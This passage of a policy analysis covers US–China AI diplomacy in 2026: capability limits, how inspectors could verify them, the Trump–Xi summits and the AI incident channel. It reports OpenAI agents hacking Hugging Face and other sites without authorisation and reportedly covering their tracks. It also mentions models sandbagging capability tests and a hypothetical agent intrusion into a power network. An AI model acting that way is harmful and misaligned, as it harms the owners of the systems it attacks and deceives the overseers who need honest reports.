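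If Qian is right, Chinese leaders would be unwise to expect relief from chip restrictions in exchange for accepting a slowdown, because Washington would still want a bigger lead. Lizzi C. Lee, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, says each country fears the other will gain a chokepoint over it. A larger American lead would reduce that fear in Washington and increase it in Beijing.

### OpenAI's capability limits

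On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported.

Such a limit works like the ceiling in the illustration. The leader would have to wait at each level until it could prove its safeguards, and the follower could use the time to catch up. A Chinese government mainly worried about being behind should prefer this to an equal cut in pace. It would still care who judges the safeguards, because if American companies or officials did, they could raise the limit whenever they were ready and hold Chinese labs below it. The proposal would also do little for China if chip controls kept its labs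 from reaching the ceiling.

Beijing does not appear to have responded publicly in the first days after the announcement. A response would be more informative than its reply to Amodei, because a capability limit does not need chip controls to work. If Chinese officials dismissed the limit as another Cold War playbook, that would support the containment explanation. If they asked for it to apply equally and for the UN to oversee it, catching up would seem the more important concern. An American government would probably have to adopt the idea before Beijing took it seriously.

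Another question is how to measure whether a model has reached the limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, argued in September that nobody can measure the frontier, but still preferred pacing to a pause.

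### What inspectors could check, and what they would see

Sacks also objected to a deal with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", unlike with Soviet nuclear weapons. How far this is true depends on what the limit covers.

A cap on computing power would be the easiest limit to check from outside. Satellite images can show large data centres, and analysts can estimate how much electricity they use. But operators can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need their records to know which. Inspectors would also have to find computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad or bought on the grey market.

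Release delays would be hard to verify, because a model's public release date does not show when the developer finished it or what its staff did with it in the meantime. A capability limit would require tests of unreleased models, and a lab could submit a weaker one. The model might also perform worse on purpose, a problem that China's own safety framework describes.

A limit on using AI to do AI research, which is close to what Amodei wants to control, would be the hardest rule to check, because someone would have to watch how a lab works from day to day. His embedded evaluators are meant to do this. They would work alongside a company's staff, much as some bank supervisors do at banks, and compare its actual training and safeguards with what it claims.

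Inspectors with that much access would see far more than they needed. In a Chinese lab, they might learn how its engineers save computing power, which is one of their few advantages. They might also find training data taken from American models, or banned Nvidia chips, and American officials could use either to justify new sanctions. Chinese inspectors in an American lab would see the methods that Washington is trying to keep from China. Both governments would also worry that an inspector could help steal a model's weights, which would give the thief the model without the work of developing it.

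Agreeing on methods would be a smaller step. In *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* (The Indian Express), Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, suggests that the two countries could decide together how to test models for dangerous cyber abilities and what counts as a reportable incident. Each could then test its own labs and share the results without letting foreigners in. Reddy does not expect this to lead to limits on capability, because companies and governments are both afraid to slow down before their rivals do.

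Sharing results would also make each government rely on the other's honesty, and neither has much experience of giving outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it kept the right to require narrow redactions, even though METR is an American organisation that Anthropic chose.

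## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Over the three meetings they set up a government dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, American officials announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but China does not appear to have confirmed it. None of these results limits what companies in either country may build.

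### Why the talks resumed

American interest in talks revived because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first kept it from the public. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led the two governments to quietly discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. One senior American official said the channel's form was undecided, but the White House wanted to use the presidents' meeting to open the conversation. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for the more ambitious step of formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

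Most of the evidence that Beijing was alarmed that spring comes from Americans, but it is believable. An American company had a model that could break into banks and government databases. Chinese officials had no access to it, so they could not test their own defences against it, and talks were one way to learn more.

A second shock came in July, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also broken into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking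 AI guardrails* (2026).

In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack, and Chinese systems could be attacked next.

### Beijing, May 2026

On 14 May, during the state visit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models. Five days later, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

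The White House fact sheet on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but not AI. Its title is about benefits for American workers, farmers and industry, so AI may simply have seemed off topic. Still, the Chinese government was more willing than the White House to put the agreement on record. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests a motive that has little to do with AI, namely Beijing's desire to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A standing dialogue between equals would help Beijing with all of these aims.

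Bessent's aim of keeping models away from non-state actors should suit both governments, because neither would have to restrain itself. But China's best labs publish models that anyone can download. A serious protocol would have to deal with those models, and neither government has publicly said how.

Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua University specialist, thought discussing chips at separate meetings might help. The two governments instead put AI into their trade talks.

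### New York and Washington, September 2026

Chinese officials went to the September talks even though Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, had warned that AI safety could become another tool of containment. Catherine Thorbecke, who reported the warning in The Korea Times, concludes that Chinese officials "clearly fear" this after watching Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls. She is probably right, but the account does not speak for the government, and its demand for proof that American rules bind American companies sounds more like a negotiating position than a refusal.

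On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the regular economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

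Trump did not build support for an agreement before the summit. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, beside Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg thinks Xi was echoing speeches at the Security Council the day before, but Xi had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July.

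The United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry listed the same three points in almost the same language. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

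The two accounts differ on one minor point of terminology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson, quoted in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, said only that China respected the American choice of words, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The White House had presented a courtesy as an agreement, which is a reason to be careful with American accounts of the next summit.

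Trump gave reporters another version of the talks. According to Al Bayan, he said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he would keep the lead. This is hard to reconcile with his statement before the summit that China wanted to leave AI alone. It also reverses the containment charge, since an American president was accusing China of using limits to hold his country back. If Xi did ask for a slowdown in American AI, that would support the catch-up explanation, but Trump is the only source for the request.

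On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether the new arrangements were closer to American thinking than to China's. Beijing had long wanted broad rules made by many countries, while Washington preferred a narrow focus on safety and warnings. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel but said China was also willing to talk with the US through the intergovernmental dialogue. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that he called this part of building a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

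Guo did not dispute the journalist's description. Beijing had accepted an incident channel that Washington proposed, in a form that suited Washington, less than a week after Bessent announced the proposal and without any easing of chip controls. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests that week. An official who saw every American initiative as a trap would have held out longer, although this channel was easy to accept because it limits nothing.

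### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November, which he had never done for another foreign leader. The presidents talked the next day, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two governments' accounts of the talks differed on AI, although they had matched closely on it in September.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
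| Beijing, May | Bessent: a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors. The fact sheet omits AI | The presidents agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, another exchange by November and an incident channel | The same three points |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |

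The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's opinion, but describes drawing up an "action plan" for the whole relationship as "agreed". The readout does not mention military decisions.

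Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These statements would have different effects. A rule that humans must be involved in *any* military decision would forbid a drone that chooses its own targets, but a rule that covers only the launch of a major operation would allow it, because a commander ordered the operation and sent the drone out. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would also allow such a drone, so the narrower rule would restrict the Chinese army very little, and it would restrict the Americans little too. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced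 an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd noted in *Bessent* (2026).

No document shows which version the presidents had in mind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported on 24 November that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. No White House text or Chinese confirmation seems to have followed by early December. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more information but got no answer before publication. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

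By contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima in 2024, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. Beijing can evidently put a military AI commitment in writing when officials have negotiated the wording beforehand, so its silence in November suggests that they had not done so.

Xinhua's sentence on human control does not fill the gap, because Xi had been saying the same thing since July. Trump's remarks at the White House on 20 November help a little, because he said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not mention the military.

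Most likely, the presidents agreed verbally on a general principle, and Bessent, who called it a major achievement of the trip, stated it in more definite terms than Beijing had accepted. Alternatively, China may have agreed privately but preferred not to publish the agreement while governments at the UN conference in Geneva were still arguing about autonomous weapons. Either way, outsiders cannot yet hold China to any new commitment.

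Even a published version would need to define which decisions people must make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. Without such definitions, Liao expects commanders under pressure to start relying on the AI's recommendations.

### Who rejected regulation

At the APEC summit, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good". Xi called for coordination on the same day. From the speeches alone, Washington appeared to be the obstacle to limits on AI.

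Xi gave up nothing by taking this position, though, because as long as Trump refuses global rules, nobody will present China with a draft agreement that restricts its labs or sends inspectors to them.

Trump's position was also less consistent than his speech suggested. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, provided the rules did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He seems to object mainly to the UN and other large bodies, and seems fairly relaxed about a private arrangement with Xi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

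### The November round

The two governments had promised to hold another round of the AI dialogue, again led by He Lifeng and Bessent, before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. He had also suggested discussing how to respond to agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

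The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed the round for 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. It may have been postponed, or it may have happened quietly, since the September round also came to light as one item in a trade briefing. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chances of safety talks had probably fallen since the Nvidia smuggling scandal, because Chinese officials saw a fight inside the US government and did not know whom to talk to.

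### What the incident channel needs

Sun Chenghao thinks the channel could become the first US–China mechanism made specifically for AI crises. In his view, its main advantage is that it requires little, since the two sides can admit they share certain weaknesses without trusting each other. He thinks it needs named contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures.

The two governments have published none of these. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. Public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

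Much depends on such details. Suppose, for example, that an American company's agents break into a Chinese power company's network while working on an unrelated task. For the channel to help, events would have to go roughly as follows.

1. The American company notices what its agents have done. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents reportedly tried to cover their tracks.
2. The company tells the US government quickly, although the news could bring lawsuits or new rules.
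3. An official decides that the case is serious enough and sends a warning, perhaps while the flaw that let the agents in is still open.
4. A Chinese official with enough authority receives the warning and passes it to the people defending the network.
5. Chinese officials believe it.

The last step may be the hardest. A government that had ordered a deliberate attack could use the same channel to blame a runaway agent, so an assurance without evidence would do little to convince the other side. The Americans would have to hand over technical records, such as the agents' instructions and a log of their actions, which could reveal how the model works. A Chinese government reporting an accident by a Chinese lab would also worry that Washington might use the report to justify sanctions.

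The first two steps depend on companies, but no role for them in the arrangement has been announced. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the channel is readily achievable, but he sees the private sector's absence as a weakness and doubts that competition will ease.

### How earlier hotlines performed

Direct lines between the two governments have a poor record in emergencies. In 1998 they agreed to set up a line between their presidents. A year later American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and according to Lim and Kok, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and American diplomats spent hours looking for a Chinese official who would take their calls.

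The defence ministries got their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined.

The problem was how China handles crises, not the telephones. Chinese officials rarely speak to foreigners in a crisis before their leaders have settled on a position, and Beijing uses silence to show anger. In all three cases, the Americans called and the Chinese considered themselves the injured party. An AI incident could easily follow the same pattern, since the AI agents known to have broken into outside systems in 2026 were American.

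One reason to expect the AI channel to last is that it comes out of the trade talks, and trade contacts have survived when others did not. In August 2022, Beijing cut off military and climate talks over Taiwan but not trade talks. A channel under He Lifeng, the vice premier for the economy, may therefore survive a dispute over Taiwan, but it might not survive one over tariffs. He Lifeng also does not command the people who would have to respond to a cyberattack.

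### Why Beijing kept talking after the new chip rule

Washington released its rule on rented chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, which gave Chinese officials an excuse to downgrade the meeting. When asked that day about an American pact with nine countries on AI supply chains, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" but said the two sides were still in touch about the summit, according to China News Service. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but Xi still went to the airport the next day.

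Some of this was courtesy from a host who had spent a year preparing the APEC summit. Xi also had the trade truce to protect. In Shenzhen he said that differences the two countries could not yet resolve "should be managed in a constructive way". Guo Shan thinks the two countries would not have extended the truce to January without regular contact.

Beijing also had reason not to blame Trump for the new curbs, and walking out would have punished a president whom Chinese leaders considered useful. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Chinese officials still see Trump as a check on harder-line people in Washington. Trump had also just put off tougher chip limits. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei thought the new curbs looked more like a power struggle inside the cabinet than a confrontation with China.

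That reasoning required them to overlook that Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also runs the department that wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. He also told CNBC that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead, although the best-known attacks of the year had come from OpenAI's agents. Chinese officials looking for proof that Washington ties AI safety to containment could have found it in that interview.

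Chinese officials kept talking anyway, mainly because neither the dialogue nor the channel required China to slow a lab or admit an inspector. Both also offered a chance to learn what American officials knew about models that Chinese officials could not test, and refusing to talk would not have restored access to the rented chips.

Beijing's tone has since hardened. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson on 1 December called the remote-access rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development. The spokesperson also complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, but did not threaten to leave the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably have to settle the delayed tariff cuts and the future of the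 truce there, according to AsiaOne. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to worsen after the new Congress convenes in January.
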